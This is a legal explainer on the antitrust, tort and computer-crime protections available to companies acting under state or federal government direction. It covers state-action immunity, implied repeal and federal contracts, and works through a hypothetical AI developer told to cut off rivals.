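# Legal immunities for companies acting under government direction

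## What a company can be protected from, and by what kind of direction

A company sometimes harms others while doing what a government wanted. A builder on a federal river project might wash away part of a farm, or an app store might drop a foreign-owned app because Congress has forbidden the store to carry it. If the injured party sues, the company will argue that the government wanted it to act as it did. American law has no general rule for when that argument protects the company. Instead, courts and Congress have created separate protections, each covering only certain kinds of direction and certain kinds of claim. In *GEO Group v. Menocal* and *Hencely v. Fluor*, both decided in 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed the protections that federal contractors can claim.

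This section compares the protections using a hypothetical company, the directed lab. It is an American developer of advanced AI that also controls chips and computing capacity which other developers rent. A government wants the lab to act against its rivals, perhaps because officials think a rival's next system is dangerous. The lab might respond in one of three ways. In a supply cut-off, it acts alone and stops providing rivals with the models, chips or computing capacity it controls. In a joint denial, it agrees with other companies, such as a chip maker and two cloud providers, to deny a rival what it needs. In an intrusion, it enters a rival's computer systems without permission and disables them. The rival may be a start-up in Texas or a laboratory in Shanghai, and some of the legal answers depend on its location.

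### The claims the lab would face

Federal antitrust law is the most expensive threat. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) summarizes the Sherman Act of 1890 as outlawing agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and, separately, monopolizing a market or trying to. A joint denial is an agreement, so it falls under the ban on restraints. A supply cut-off is the act of one company, so a rival who challenges it has to prove monopolization or an attempt at it. That is usually harder to prove, because a business may ordinarily choose its customers.

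Under the Clayton Act of 1914 (in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*), anyone injured in their "business or property" by an antitrust violation can recover three times the loss plus a reasonable attorney's fee, and has four years to sue. This includes the rival and may include a customer who paid more once the rival was gone. The United States can claim triple damages for its own losses, and a state attorney general can sue on behalf of the state's residents. Private plaintiffs can also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. An injunction might matter more to the directed lab than the money, because it would undo what the government wanted.

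The Sherman Act also carries criminal penalties. The maximum fine for a corporation is $100 million or, if greater, twice the conspirators' gain or twice the victims' loss. An individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Statutes*, a chapter of its guidance for federal prosecutors, reserves criminal charges for "naked" restraints among competitors, such as price fixing and bid rigging. A supply cut-off is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted criminally, though the risk is greater for a joint denial that includes the lab's own competitors. Most states also have antitrust laws, which their attorneys general or private plaintiffs enforce, so a company with a defense to the federal claim may still face a state one.

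The remaining civil claims are more ordinary. The rival could sue under tort law, the mostly state-made law of wrongful injury, for interference with its business or, after an intrusion, for damage to its systems. Any customer whose supply contract the lab breaks can sue for breach, including a rival that rented computing capacity from the lab.

A company that breaks into computers also risks liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, lists seven categories of conduct that the act prohibits, including taking information through unauthorized access and knowingly sending code that damages a computer. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a first offender who intentionally causes damage by sending such code faces up to ten years in prison if,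 for example, the losses reach $5,000 within a year or the damage affects ten or more computers. Federal prosecutors bring the criminal case, and the victim can sue within two years for compensatory damages (not triple) and an injunction. The act also covers computers outside the United States whose use affects American commerce, which may well include the servers of the laboratory in Shanghai.

### Five protections that often go by one name

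Lawyers and companies tend to call any protection against such claims an "immunity". The word covers at least five different kinds of protection, and a company that confuses them can badly misjudge its legal exposure.

An immunity from suit is a right not to go through a lawsuit at all, while a defense to liability is a reason, decided by the court during the case, why a defendant does not have to pay. The Supreme Court explained in *GEO Group* (reproduced by FindLaw) that a defendant with a defense argues that the conduct was lawful, whereas a claim of immunity does not depend on whether it was. The difference shows most in the timing of appeals. A defendant wrongly refused an immunity can usually appeal at once, since a trial would already destroy the right, but one wrongly refused a defense normally has to wait for the final judgment. According to a note for practitioners in Illinois Lawyer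 Now (2026), defendants without an early appeal must plan to litigate through summary judgment or trial before a higher court can correct the error, and that affects the pressure to settle.

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law where the two conflict. Preemption can defeat a state tort claim, but not a claim under a federal statute such as the Sherman Act. An official's wishes alone cannot preempt state law. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Supreme Court repeated the rule that the conflicting federal law must come from the Constitution or a valid statute, although the Court also recognizes a few areas of "uniquely federal" interest in which judges may displace state law themselves.

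Under an indemnity, the government promises to repay what the company has to pay. The company remains the defendant and can still lose the case. How much it gets back depends on the wording of the promise and on whether the government has the authority and the money to keep it.

Weaker still is a promise not to enforce, in which an official says the government will not bring its own claims. A recent example concerns the video app TikTok. Under a 2024 law, app stores and hosting companies had to drop the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The penalty was $5,000 per American user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The TikTok ban that wasn't*, therefore put the companies' exposure at close to a trillion dollars. President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. In letters of April 2025 (Department of Justice, *Enforcement of the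 Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, 2025), Attorney General Pam Bondi assured the companies that they had broken no law. She also told Apple and Google that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims the United States might have had". The letters to Amazon, Microsoft and Akamai lack that sentence.

The value of such a letter is doubtful. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, argued that even the stronger wording would probably not bind a later administration. An earlier analysis on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, reached the same conclusion and noted that the five-year limitation period leaves a new administration time to sue. Akamai told investors in its annual report that it had "no assurance" of escaping liability. The TikTok companies were still better placed than the directed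 lab, because on the department's reading only the Attorney General could enforce that law. A rival or a state attorney general can sue the lab without asking the Justice Department, whatever federal officials have promised.

### One lawsuit under each protection

Suppose the directed lab takes part in a joint denial and a rival in Texas sues. The rival proves antitrust losses of $100 million, which the court triples to $300 million. It also proves a separate loss of $40 million under state tort law because the lab persuaded others to break customer contracts. The lab must pay the rival's attorneys $10 million. Its own lawyers cost a total of $2 million up to an early ruling, $12 million up to the end of the exchange of evidence, and $25 million through trial. An appeal on a single point costs $1 million more. These figures are invented, and each row of the table assumes that the lab has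 only that protection.

| Protection | Course of the case | Final cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| None | The lab loses at trial | $375 million |
| Immunity from suit | The judge dismisses the case early, or refuses and an appeals court reverses at once | $2 million or $3 million |
| Defense to liability | The judge accepts it after the exchange of evidence, or refuses and an appeals court reverses after trial | $12 million or $26 million |
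| Preemption | The state tort claim falls; the antitrust claim goes on and the lab loses | $335 million |
| Indemnity for damages and the rival's fees | The lab loses, pays $375 million in all and gets $350 million back | $25 million |
| Promise not to enforce | The rival's suit goes on as before and the lab loses | $375 million |

With either the immunity or a successful defense, the lab owes the rival nothing, but the defense can cost about nine times as much and is riskier. If the lab's lawyers put the defense's chance of success at 90 percent, the lab still faces an expected cost of roughly $60 million: $25 million for the trial plus a tenth of the $350 million it would owe if it lost. Settling for $50 million would then be sensible, even for a lab that is probably in the right. An indemnity looks cheap in the table only because the table's figure is based on the government paying promptly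 and in full. The promise not to enforce doesn't help in this suit, but it can protect the lab from a criminal fine that federal prosecutors might otherwise seek. If the victim lost $100 million, the maximum fine would be at least $200 million, twice the loss.

### How strongly the government has spoken

The form of the government's wish matters as much as the kind of protection. Five levels of direction, from the weakest to the strongest, cover most of what a government might do:

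1. Tolerance: officials learn that the lab has stopped supplying a rival, and do nothing.
2. Request: a White House adviser telephones the lab's chief executive and asks for the cut-off.
3. Authorization: the Defense Department signs a contract under which the lab is to withhold computing capacity from a named rival.
4. Binding order: an official with power under the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct private industry for national defense, orders the lab to serve the government's orders ahead of everyone else's.
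5. Statute: Congress itself forbids companies to supply a named firm, as it did with TikTok.

Protection tends to increase as government direction becomes more formal, from tolerance to statute, but not evenly. One reason is that officials can direct only what the law allows them to, so a formal order that exceeds an official's powers may protect the lab no better than the telephone call. Another is that the direction may be too vague. If a contract requires the lab to help preserve the country's lead in AI but doesn't mention breaking into a competitor's servers, a lab that chooses to do so will have trouble presenting the break-in as the government's choice.

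### Why the government's own immunity stays behind

The United States has sovereign immunity, which means nobody can sue it unless Congress has consented by statute. The Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to extend this immunity to companies doing the government's work. Its opinion in *GEO Group* quotes Justice Holmes's old statement that the immunity "does not extend to those that act[ ] in its name". Part of the reason, as Justice Alito wrote in a separate opinion in that case, is that the immunity spares governments the indignity of answering to a court, and a private company has no such dignity to protect.

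In *Hencely* the Supreme Court added that those who sell goods or services to the government are not government agencies. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a state can regulate or tax them on the same terms as any private company. The Court also cited *Little v. Barreme* (1804), in which a naval captain had seized a Danish ship on instructions from the Secretary of the Navy. The instructions went beyond what Congress had authorized, so Captain Little owed the ship's owner damages despite his "pure intention". A lab that acted only on a phone call from Washington would have a weaker defense. Congress can change the result, but only by statute, as it has for contractors in the atomic weapons testing program, among others.

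### Why it matters which government spoke

Federal and state governments can protect a company from different things. Direction from a state can take conduct outside federal antitrust law. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a challenge to a California program that controlled the marketing of raisins, the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain states' own policies. The law firm WilmerHale attributes the doctrine to respect for states as sovereigns and notes that courts later extended it, on conditions, to private companies acting under a state's program.

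No such respect is at stake when a federal official directs the lab. Congress wrote the antitrust laws, so an official who asks a company to ignore them is asking it to put the executive's wishes above a federal statute. Courts sometimes find that a federal regulatory scheme has implicitly displaced antitrust law, but WilmerHale describes this as the exception, which applies only where the two cannot be reconciled. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*, the exchange's members had jointly cut off a dealer's direct telephone lines. The exchange argued that Congress had told it to regulate itself, but the Court let the dealer sue.

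The positions reverse for state tort claims. Federal law is supreme over state law, so a federal command with a proper legal basis can displace a state's tort rules. A governor cannot displace federal law in the same way. For example, apart from an exception for the lawful work of police and intelligence agencies, a state's approval would not excuse an intrusion under the federal computer crime statute. Government direction can therefore be a strong defense or no defense at all. For the directed lab, that depends on who gave the direction, what form it took, and which claims it protects against.

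## State-action antitrust immunity: when a US state directs the conduct

State-action immunity grew out of *Parker v. Brown*. It can cover a private company that follows a state's policy under the state's supervision. It is the most valuable protection a state can offer a lab whose conduct it directs, because it defeats the federal claim for triple damages. A federal official cannot confer it, because it rests on respect for the states.

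The term "immunity" slightly overstates this protection. In *Megatel Homes v. City of Mansfield* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, cited an earlier ruling that describes the doctrine as "a defense against liability". The court also required the city claiming the protection to prove that it applied. A lab that relies on a state's direction should therefore probably budget for a full trial, even if it expects to win.

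### The raisin case

In 1940, one part of California produced almost all the raisins eaten in the United States and nearly half the world's crop. A state law let officials limit how many raisins reached the market. As *Parker v. Brown* (1943) describes the procedure, ten producers could petition a state commission for a marketing program. The commission held a public hearing and had to find that the program would prevent waste without giving growers unreasonable profits. A committee, chosen by a state official mostly from the growers' nominees, then drafted the program. The program took effect if the commission approved it and 65 percent of the producers, owning 51 percent of the acreage, consented.

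Under the 1940 program, a grower could sell only 30 percent of his standard raisins through ordinary channels. The rest went into pools that the committee controlled, and selling outside the program was a crime. The price to growers rose from $45 a ton to $55 or more. Porter Brown, a grower and packer who had already contracted to sell more than 760 tons of the crop, sued to stop officials from enforcing the program against him.

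Chief Justice Stone's opinion for a unanimous Supreme Court began by conceding a good deal. The Court assumed that the program would have violated the Sherman Act if the growers had set it up by private agreement, and that Congress could have forbidden states to run such programs. The remaining question was whether Congress had done so. Stone's argument that it had not runs roughly as follows:

1. Under the Constitution the states are sovereign, except where Congress has validly limited their authority.
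2. A court should not lightly conclude that Congress meant to take away a state's control over its own officers when Congress did not say so.
3. The Sherman Act does not mention restraints by states, and its sponsor told Congress that it prevented only "business combinations".
4. The raisin program drew its force from the legislature's command and not from an agreement among growers.
5. Therefore the program was an act of government, which the Sherman Act does not prohibit.

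The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because growers had proposed the program, helped to draft it and voted on it. Stone replied that the vote was only one of the conditions the legislature had chosen, and that the state had adopted the program and enforced it with penalties. The second premise is a rule for reading statutes, not a constitutional right, so Congress could withdraw the protection with a clear statement.

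Stone also warned that a state cannot confer immunity simply by permitting companies to break the Sherman Act, or by "declaring that their action is lawful". California had replaced competition with its own decision. A law that merely let the directed lab deny computing capacity to anyone it chose would leave the decision with the lab, and would look much more like the authorization Stone warned about.

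### Two conditions for private companies

Brown had sued state officials, but the Supreme Court later extended the doctrine to private defendants, because an opponent could otherwise defeat any state program by suing the companies that took part in it. The test for such companies comes from *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). California required wine producers to file contracts or schedules fixing the prices at which wholesalers sold to retailers, and it fined wholesalers who charged less. Midcal, a wholesaler, admitted selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the filed price and challenged the pricing system.

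To grant immunity, the Court required the state to have "clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed" the restraint as its policy, and to actively supervise the policy itself. California met the first condition, since the legislature had plainly meant to permit price maintenance. It failed the second because officials enforced whatever prices the producers chose, without setting them, reviewing whether they were reasonable or monitoring the market. The Court called this a "gauzy cloak" of state involvement over private price fixing. A state that took over liquor distribution completely would have been immune.

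### Clear articulation: what the legislature must have decided

A state agency's wishes are not necessarily state policy. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), lawyers in Fairfax County followed a minimum fee schedule that the state bar, itself a state agency, enforced. They still had no immunity, because Virginia as sovereign had not required the schedule, and the state's supreme court had even told lawyers not to let such schedules control them. It was not enough that the state had "prompted" the conduct. A letter from a state AI office urging the directed lab to drop a customer would be an even weaker basis for immunity.

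*Goldfarb* also contained language suggesting that a state had to compel conduct for it to be immune. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference v. United States* (1985). Trucking companies in four southeastern states could agree on rates and propose them jointly to state commissions, but each could also file its own. An appeals court had reasoned that a state has no interest in whether companies do something it leaves optional. The Supreme Court thought a state might want both the convenience of joint filings and the chance that some company would undercut them. It added that a compulsion rule would encourage states to order restraints they would otherwise only allow, which could reduce competition further.

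The Court said that compulsion is still often the best evidence of a state's policy. But the policy has to come from the legislature, since the commissions could not have immunized the truckers by themselves. Statutes in three of the states expressly permitted joint rates, while Mississippi's only required the commission to prescribe "just and reasonable" rates. The Court accepted Mississippi's statute too, because the legislature had clearly taken rate-setting away from the market and could leave the details to officials.

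In later cases, courts had to decide how much they could infer from a statute that does not mention competition. The Fourth Circuit, which covers the Carolinas and nearby states, reviewed these cases in *Cherry Grove Beach Gear v. City of North Myrtle Beach* (2025). In *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire* (1985), state law let a city refuse to treat sewage from neighboring areas, and the city used this power to also win the business of collecting and transporting it. The Supreme Court found the law sufficient because harm to competition was a "foreseeable result" of a power to refuse service.

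The Court tightened this standard in *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013). Georgia had given local hospital authorities the power to acquire hospitals, and one authority proposed a purchase that would have given it 86 percent of the market for acute-care hospital services sold to commercial health plans around Albany, Georgia, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2013). The Court unanimously refused immunity. As Justia's summary of *Phoebe Putney* (2013) explains, states routinely give ordinary corporations the same powers, and a legislature does not adopt a policy of displacing competition merely because it could foresee that those powers would be misused. Loss of competition must now be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of the power that the legislature granted. A company's freedom to choose its customers is as ordinary as its power to buy property,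 so a statute that only confirms that freedom does very little to support the lab's claim to immunity.

### Active supervision: what officials must actually do

A state agency can approve a company's conduct without making a real decision about it. In *Cantor v. Detroit Edison* (1976), a seller of light bulbs sued an electric utility that supplied bulbs to its customers under a tariff the state's utility commission had approved. A majority of the Supreme Court found that the utility had no immunity, because the commission had passively accepted the tariff.

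In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), title insurers jointly set fees and filed them with state regulators, and the fees could take effect if the regulators did nothing. The Court found no active supervision where regulators had let filings through without examining them, and it held that the "mere potential" for supervision cannot replace an actual decision by the state. The truckers' rates in *Southern Motor Carriers* could also take effect if a commission did nothing, but the federal government had conceded in that case that the supervision was adequate. A company relying on *Southern Motor Carriers* today cannot count on the same concession.

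Supervision also fails if the supervisors are competitors. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015, reproduced on FindLaw) concerned a state board on which practicing dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of the eight seats. After dentists complained that beauty salons and mall kiosks were whitening teeth for less, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, often warning that practicing dentistry without a license is a crime. It also suggested that mall operators consider expelling the kiosks. The newcomers then left the market. State law did not define teeth whitening as dentistry, and the board never issued a formal rule, which an independent commission would have had to approve.

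*North Carolina Dental* held that a board controlled by active market participants needs supervision like any private company, even if the state calls it an agency. It also set a few requirements for all supervision. The supervisor must review the substance of the decision and not just the procedure, have the power to veto or modify it, and actually reach a decision. The supervisor also may not be an active market participant. Beyond these requirements, the test is flexible and depends on whether the review gives "realistic assurance" that the conduct promotes state policy and not merely the company's own interests.

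### The doctrine in recent appeals

The outcome in *Megatel* depended on which party the state had authorized. A developer owned about 517 acres outside the city of Mansfield, Texas. The state had given a water district the exclusive right to supply water there, but the district's contract with the city barred the district from serving the area without the city's consent. According to the developer, the city told it that "if you control the tap you kinda control the world" and demanded annexation and various fees.

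The trial court granted the city immunity because Texas law openly treats water utilities as monopolies. The Fifth Circuit reversed in May 2026 because Texas had given the monopoly to the water district, and nothing in the state's water code allowed the city to act anticompetitively on that land. The directed lab could easily make the same mistake of relying on a monopoly the state gave to someone else. Suppose a state licenses one cloud company to supply computing capacity for large AI training runs, and the lab has a contractual veto over that company's customers. The state's policy would not protect the lab's use of the veto, even if it protected the cloud company.

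In *Cherry Grove*, decided in December 2025, the Fourth Circuit ruled for North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, which had reserved for its own staff the job of setting up rented chairs and umbrellas on the beach. State law allowed the city to give a private beach safety company the exclusive right to rent out such equipment. A company the city had shut out argued that the law did not allow the city to keep the monopoly for itself. The court disagreed, reasoning that a legislature that lets a city create a monopoly has plainly contemplated the loss of competition. It also declined to make an exception for governments that compete in the market themselves.

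The two rulings are easier to reconcile given that North Myrtle Beach had the power to grant the monopoly it kept, whereas Mansfield had no such power over the developer's land. But *Cherry Grove* stretches the statute further than *Megatel* would suggest. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Moss and Lee (2026) asked the Supreme Court to adopt the market-participant exception and to consider whether the Fourth Circuit had eroded the clear articulation test. In May 2026 the justices asked the city to respond, and it filed its opposition in July, according to the Court's docket.

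Neither case helps a private company much, because cities do not have to meet the supervision condition. The Supreme Court excuses them because they answer to voters and have no private interest in fixing prices. But private companies do sometimes succeed. Two Chicago drivers sued the company that runs the city's parking meters. The trial judge dismissed their antitrust claims under *Parker*, according to the appeals court opinion on FindLaw, and the appeals court affirmed in 2023.

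### A supply cut-off under two statutes

Suppose California enacts a one-sentence law requiring developers of advanced AI to "take all reasonable steps to keep dangerous capabilities out of unsafe hands". A lab covered by the law cites this duty and stops renting computing capacity to its closest competitor, a start-up in Texas. The start-up sues for monopolization.

The lab will point to the word "shall", since compulsion is good evidence of a state's policy. But the statute compels only safety measures and does not require the lab to cut off the start-up. The lab could have screened its customers or monitored what they ran, and either step would have left the start-up in business. Losing a competitor is not the ordinary result of a duty to take safety measures. Mississippi's brief statute was enough in the trucking case because the legislature had given the decision to a commission, whereas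 this statute leaves the decision to the lab.

A 2018 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the West Coast, supports the same conclusion. Seattle had passed an ordinance allowing drivers to bargain collectively with companies such as Uber and Lyft. According to Justia's summary of *Chamber of Commerce v. Seattle* (2018), the court found no clear state policy authorizing private parties to fix the fees that drivers paid those companies, and no active supervision. The lab would probably fail both conditions too, and would then face the start-up's claim without state-action immunity.

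Now suppose the legislature passes a specific law. It finds that competition is an unsafe way to allocate computing capacity for the largest training runs, and orders the lab to refuse capacity to any developer whose next system poses a serious risk of catastrophic harm. The lab must file each refusal and its evidence with a state agency, and the refused developer may reply. Agency staff, none of whom has a stake in an AI company, approve, change or veto the refusal within 30 days.

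This statute almost certainly meets the first condition. It openly displaces competition and names the lab as the company that must act, which answers the objection in *Megatel*. Whether the lab meets the second condition depends on how the agency uses its powers. Suppose the lab files 40 refusals in the first year, and the agency decides 31 but lets the deadline pass on the other nine, which take effect automatically. After *Ticor*, the lab has a strong defense for the 31 but probably none for the nine. If each of those nine rivals proves an antitrust loss of $5 million, the lab owes them $135 million after tripling, even though the agency might have approved all nine refusals if it had reviewed them. The lab can reduce this risk by continuing to supply each rival until the agency approves the refusal in writing.

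If executives of AI companies held most of the seats on the agency's board, its approvals would not count as supervision under *North Carolina Dental*. The lab's private satisfaction at losing a competitor probably won't matter if the agency is independent and actually supervises the conduct. The Supreme Court has refused to take immunity away after the fact by questioning an otherwise immune party's motives, which is one reason it insists on the two conditions.

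The same test applies to a joint denial, as the truckers' joint rates show, but there the lab may also be able to argue that no agreement existed. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), a challenge to rent control, the Supreme Court held that a restraint a government imposes unilaterally is not an agreement just because everyone has to obey it. If the agency chose which developer to exclude and separately ordered the lab, the chip maker and the cloud providers to refuse to deal with it, the developer might be unable to prove any agreement among them. The lab loses that argument if the companies worked out the exclusion together and then asked the agency to adopt it.

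### What the lab would still have to worry about

State-action immunity protects only against federal antitrust claims, and plaintiffs often bring state-law claims in the same suit. The Texas developer also alleged tortious interference, fraud and negligent misrepresentation. The trial judge dismissed its antitrust claims but left it free to bring the state-law claims again. The Chicago drivers added a claim under the Illinois consumer fraud law.

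If California orders the cut-off, it can also change its own antitrust and tort law to permit it, and a California court might read the specific order as overriding more general duties. But California cannot change Texas law, so if a court decides that Texas law governs the start-up's injury, the lab may have to pay damages for doing what the California statute required.

The statute may also be unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has not legislated. Courts usually strike down a state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses. They can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefit, although that is harder to prove.

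Brown also made a constitutional argument of this kind, which failed, according to an encyclopedia entry on *Parker v. Brown*. But the raisin program restricted California's own growers. It also had federal support: Agriculture Department officials had helped to draft it, and a federal agency had lent more than $5 million against the pooled raisins. The Court relied on that support in finding no conflict with federal farm legislation, and it left open how it would have ruled otherwise. A California law that cut off developers in Texas but spared those in San Francisco would be much harder to defend, particularly if federal officials opposed it. If a court struck the law down, the lab might have refused a competitor with no valid state policy behind the refusal. It could argue that it had relied on the statute in good faith, but it would be unwise to count on that.

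### Federalism or political accountability?

Lawyers disagree about what state-action immunity is for, and *Public-Private Divide in Parker State-Action Immunity*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the Supreme Court's case law as "largely muddled since its inception". On one view, the doctrine is about federalism, and a federal court should ask only whether the state has acted, even if the state regulates its economy badly or corruptly. Justice Alito took roughly this position in his dissent in *North Carolina Dental*, which Justices Scalia and Thomas joined. He thought the dental board was immune because the legislature had made it a state agency. North Carolina warned that the majority's rule would discourage dedicated citizens from serving on such boards. The majority replied that states could pay for the members' legal defense and indemnify them, or could supervise the boards.

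On the other view, the doctrine is about political accountability. A state can suspend competition, but it must take responsibility openly so that voters know whom to blame. The majority in *North Carolina Dental* spoke in these terms when it required the state to accept accountability for the conduct it permits. Volokh (2020), in *Antitrust Immunity, State Administrative Law, and the Nature of the State*, presents the case as part of a long effort by federal courts to define "the State", and notes that the Court declined to rely on the label a state gives an agency. He calls the decision only a potential revolution in antitrust law because so much depends on what counts as active supervision.

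Accountability seems to explain the rules for private companies better than federalism does. If respect for a sovereign legislature were enough for immunity, California's wine law should have been immune, because the legislature had stated its policy plainly. Federalism better explains why the Court does not ask whether a policy is wise or efficient once it is the state's own.

The stronger complaint that the doctrine protects too much is that it lets a state harm people outside its borders. More than 90 percent of California's raisins went to buyers in other states or abroad, who paid the higher price and had no vote in California. Neither of the two conditions prevents this. The directed lab's home state could adopt a clear policy, supervise it carefully and answer to its own voters for it, while most of the harm fell on a competitor in Texas and its customers.

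## Federal direction as an answer to an antitrust claim

Federal direction usually protects a company less against an antitrust claim than state direction does. State-action immunity under *Parker* and *Midcal* is based on respect for the states, so it does not cover federal direction. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, drew this distinction in *Name.Space, Inc. v. Network Solutions, Inc.* (2000).

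Federal exemptions from antitrust law have to come from Congress. In *The Regulated Conduct Defence* (2011), a paper for the OECD, the US government wrote that American antitrust law has no general defense for conduct that an agency regulates. Congress has instead exempted particular activities. For example, the Department of Transportation can immunize agreements among airlines on international routes, and a railroad merger is immune if the Surface Transportation Board approves it.

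Even an exemption that an expert agency administers can turn out badly. In 1996 the Justice Department advised the board to reject a merger between two of the three major railroads in the western United States. The board approved it, and according to the same paper a breakdown in service then cost shippers billions of dollars. (The Justice Department had lost that argument, so its government's account may not be neutral.)

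Congress has not passed an antitrust exemption specifically for AI companies that deny a rival computing capacity. A lab that did so at the government's direction could instead argue that officials approved of its conduct, that a government contract allowed it, that a regulatory statute implicitly displaced antitrust law, or that the lab shares the government's own immunity.

### Informal approval and the oil companies

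In the early 1930s, new oil fields in East Texas produced so much that crude oil at one point sold for 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Congress responded to the wider economic crisis with the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. Under this act, the President could approve a code of conduct for an industry, and companies that complied with it were exempt from antitrust law.

The Secretary of the Interior, who administered the petroleum code, told an industry committee that its task was "to stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis". In July 1934 he wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice-president of the oil company Socony-Vacuum, "requesting and authorizing" him to form local committees that would end price wars. Arnott and his colleagues formed more than fifty committees, and federal officials worked closely with them.

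At a committee meeting in January 1935, independent refiners complained about low gasoline prices. The major oil companies then began buying the independents' surplus gasoline, which the independents could not store and had been selling at whatever price they could get. The federal government prosecuted the major companies for fixing prices, and a jury convicted them. The companies argued that officials had known of the buying and encouraged it.

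The Supreme Court rejected this defense in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). Congress had specified how a company could obtain immunity, and the defendants had not obtained the necessary approval for their buying programs. Government employees may have "winked at them or tacitly approved them", but that did not confer immunity. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, "virtual volunteers" would set national policy in place of Congress and its delegates. The Court also considered it irrelevant that the buying might have served the general aims of the 1933 act. Even a valid approval would have lapsed when the act expired in June 1935, and the companies kept buying well into 1936.

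The directed lab could try to distinguish the case in two ways. First, the Secretary's letter was about local price wars, and the later buying program went well beyond it. A lab with a letter describing exactly what it did would have better evidence, but it would still have to show that the official who wrote the letter had the power to suspend the Sherman Act. Second, the Court relied on the specific procedure in the 1933 act. This doesn't help the lab much either, because Section 708 of the DPA now provides a procedure for certain agreements among competitors, and a lab that ignored it would be in much the same position as the oil companies.

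### What a contracting officer can promise

*Otter Tail* shows that even a contract, which is more formal than a letter, doesn't necessarily provide immunity. Otter Tail Power sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When Elbow Lake, Minnesota, and Hankinson, North Dakota, voted to set up their own electricity systems, the company refused to sell them wholesale power. According to the opinion on FindLaw, it also refused to carry power to them from other suppliers, although it was able to. The directed lab might cut off computing capacity in much the same way.

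In *Otter Tail Power Company v. United States* (1973), Otter Tail defended itself partly by citing its contracts with the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that used the company's lines to deliver power. The contracts barred anyone from using the lines to supply towns that Otter Tail had previously served. The Supreme Court held that these restrictions violated the Sherman Act. It said that the officials who sign an agency's contracts cannot exempt anyone from the Act, a sentence the Second Circuit later quoted. Whether such a contract is valid depends on the statutes under which the agency operates.

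The company also argued that federal regulation of electricity had displaced antitrust law. A federal commission could order a utility to connect its system to another, and Elbow Lake had obtained such an order. But the Court found that Congress had mostly left these arrangements to voluntary dealing, and it was reluctant to exempt decisions based on "business judgment and not regulatory coercion". Justice Stewart, writing for three justices who dissented in part, thought the majority had applied ordinary antitrust principles to an industry where they did not fit. He would have left the utility's refusals to the commission.

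*Otter Tail* is weaker authority against a contract term that the government wanted. As the Second Circuit explained, the Bureau had accepted the restrictions only because the company insisted, and they hindered the Bureau's policy. A lab would be in a better position if the Defense Department had drafted the clause and could explain why the department needed it.

### When regulation displaces antitrust law

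Implied repeal occurs when a court finds that a regulatory statute has displaced antitrust law without an express provision. In *Silver*, the stock exchange that cut off a dealer's telephone lines could not rely on implied repeal, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, had no power to review how exchanges enforced their rules in individual cases. Implied repeal did protect brokers' fixed commissions in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), where the SEC had direct authority over the commissions and had actively reviewed them for 15 years.

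The leading modern case is *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007). Sixty investors sued ten investment banks that had helped several hundred technology companies go public. The investors alleged that the banks had agreed to sell the most popular shares only to buyers who promised to buy more shares later at rising prices, paid unusually high commissions, or took less attractive securities as well.

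The Supreme Court asked whether the securities laws and the antitrust claim were "clearly incompatible". It considered four factors:

1. whether regulators had legal authority to supervise the conduct;
2. whether they actually used that authority;
3. whether applying both sets of laws would risk conflicting guidance, duties or standards of conduct;
4. whether the conduct was squarely within the area of market activity that the regulatory law covered.

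The banks easily satisfied every factor except the third, a conflict between the securities and antitrust laws. The SEC had itself disapproved of the alleged practices, so the banks could apparently have obeyed both. The Court still found a conflict because the line between forbidden and permitted joint selling was so fine that juries without expertise would probably draw it inconsistently, and banks would then avoid useful cooperation that the SEC allowed. Antitrust suits were also less necessary because the SEC enforced its own rules and injured investors could sue under the securities laws. Critics objected that an agency's authority over some conduct should not protect companies from antitrust claims when the agency has forbidden that conduct.

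*Credit Suisse* could have made implied repeal much easier to establish, but lower courts seem to have read it cautiously. Sagers reports in *The Doctrine of Implied Repeal and the Federal Instrumentality Rule* that, when he wrote, later courts had found implied repeal only for securities listed on exchanges. In MCI's older case against AT&T, which WilmerHale cites, the court held that even pervasive regulation does not immunize conduct that a company starts voluntarily.

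### Borrowing the government's own immunity

The Supreme Court held in 1941 that the United States is not a "person" under the Sherman Act. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a maker of mail sacks accused the Postal Service of suppressing competition to supply them, and an appeals court allowed the claim. The U.S. Department of Justice explained in its brief that a court must first ask whether Congress has waived an agency's immunity from suit, and then whether the statute behind the claim applies to the agency. The Supreme Court ruled for the Postal Service on the second question. Congress had allowed people to sue the Postal Service, but it was still part of the United States and so not a "person" that could be sued under antitrust law.

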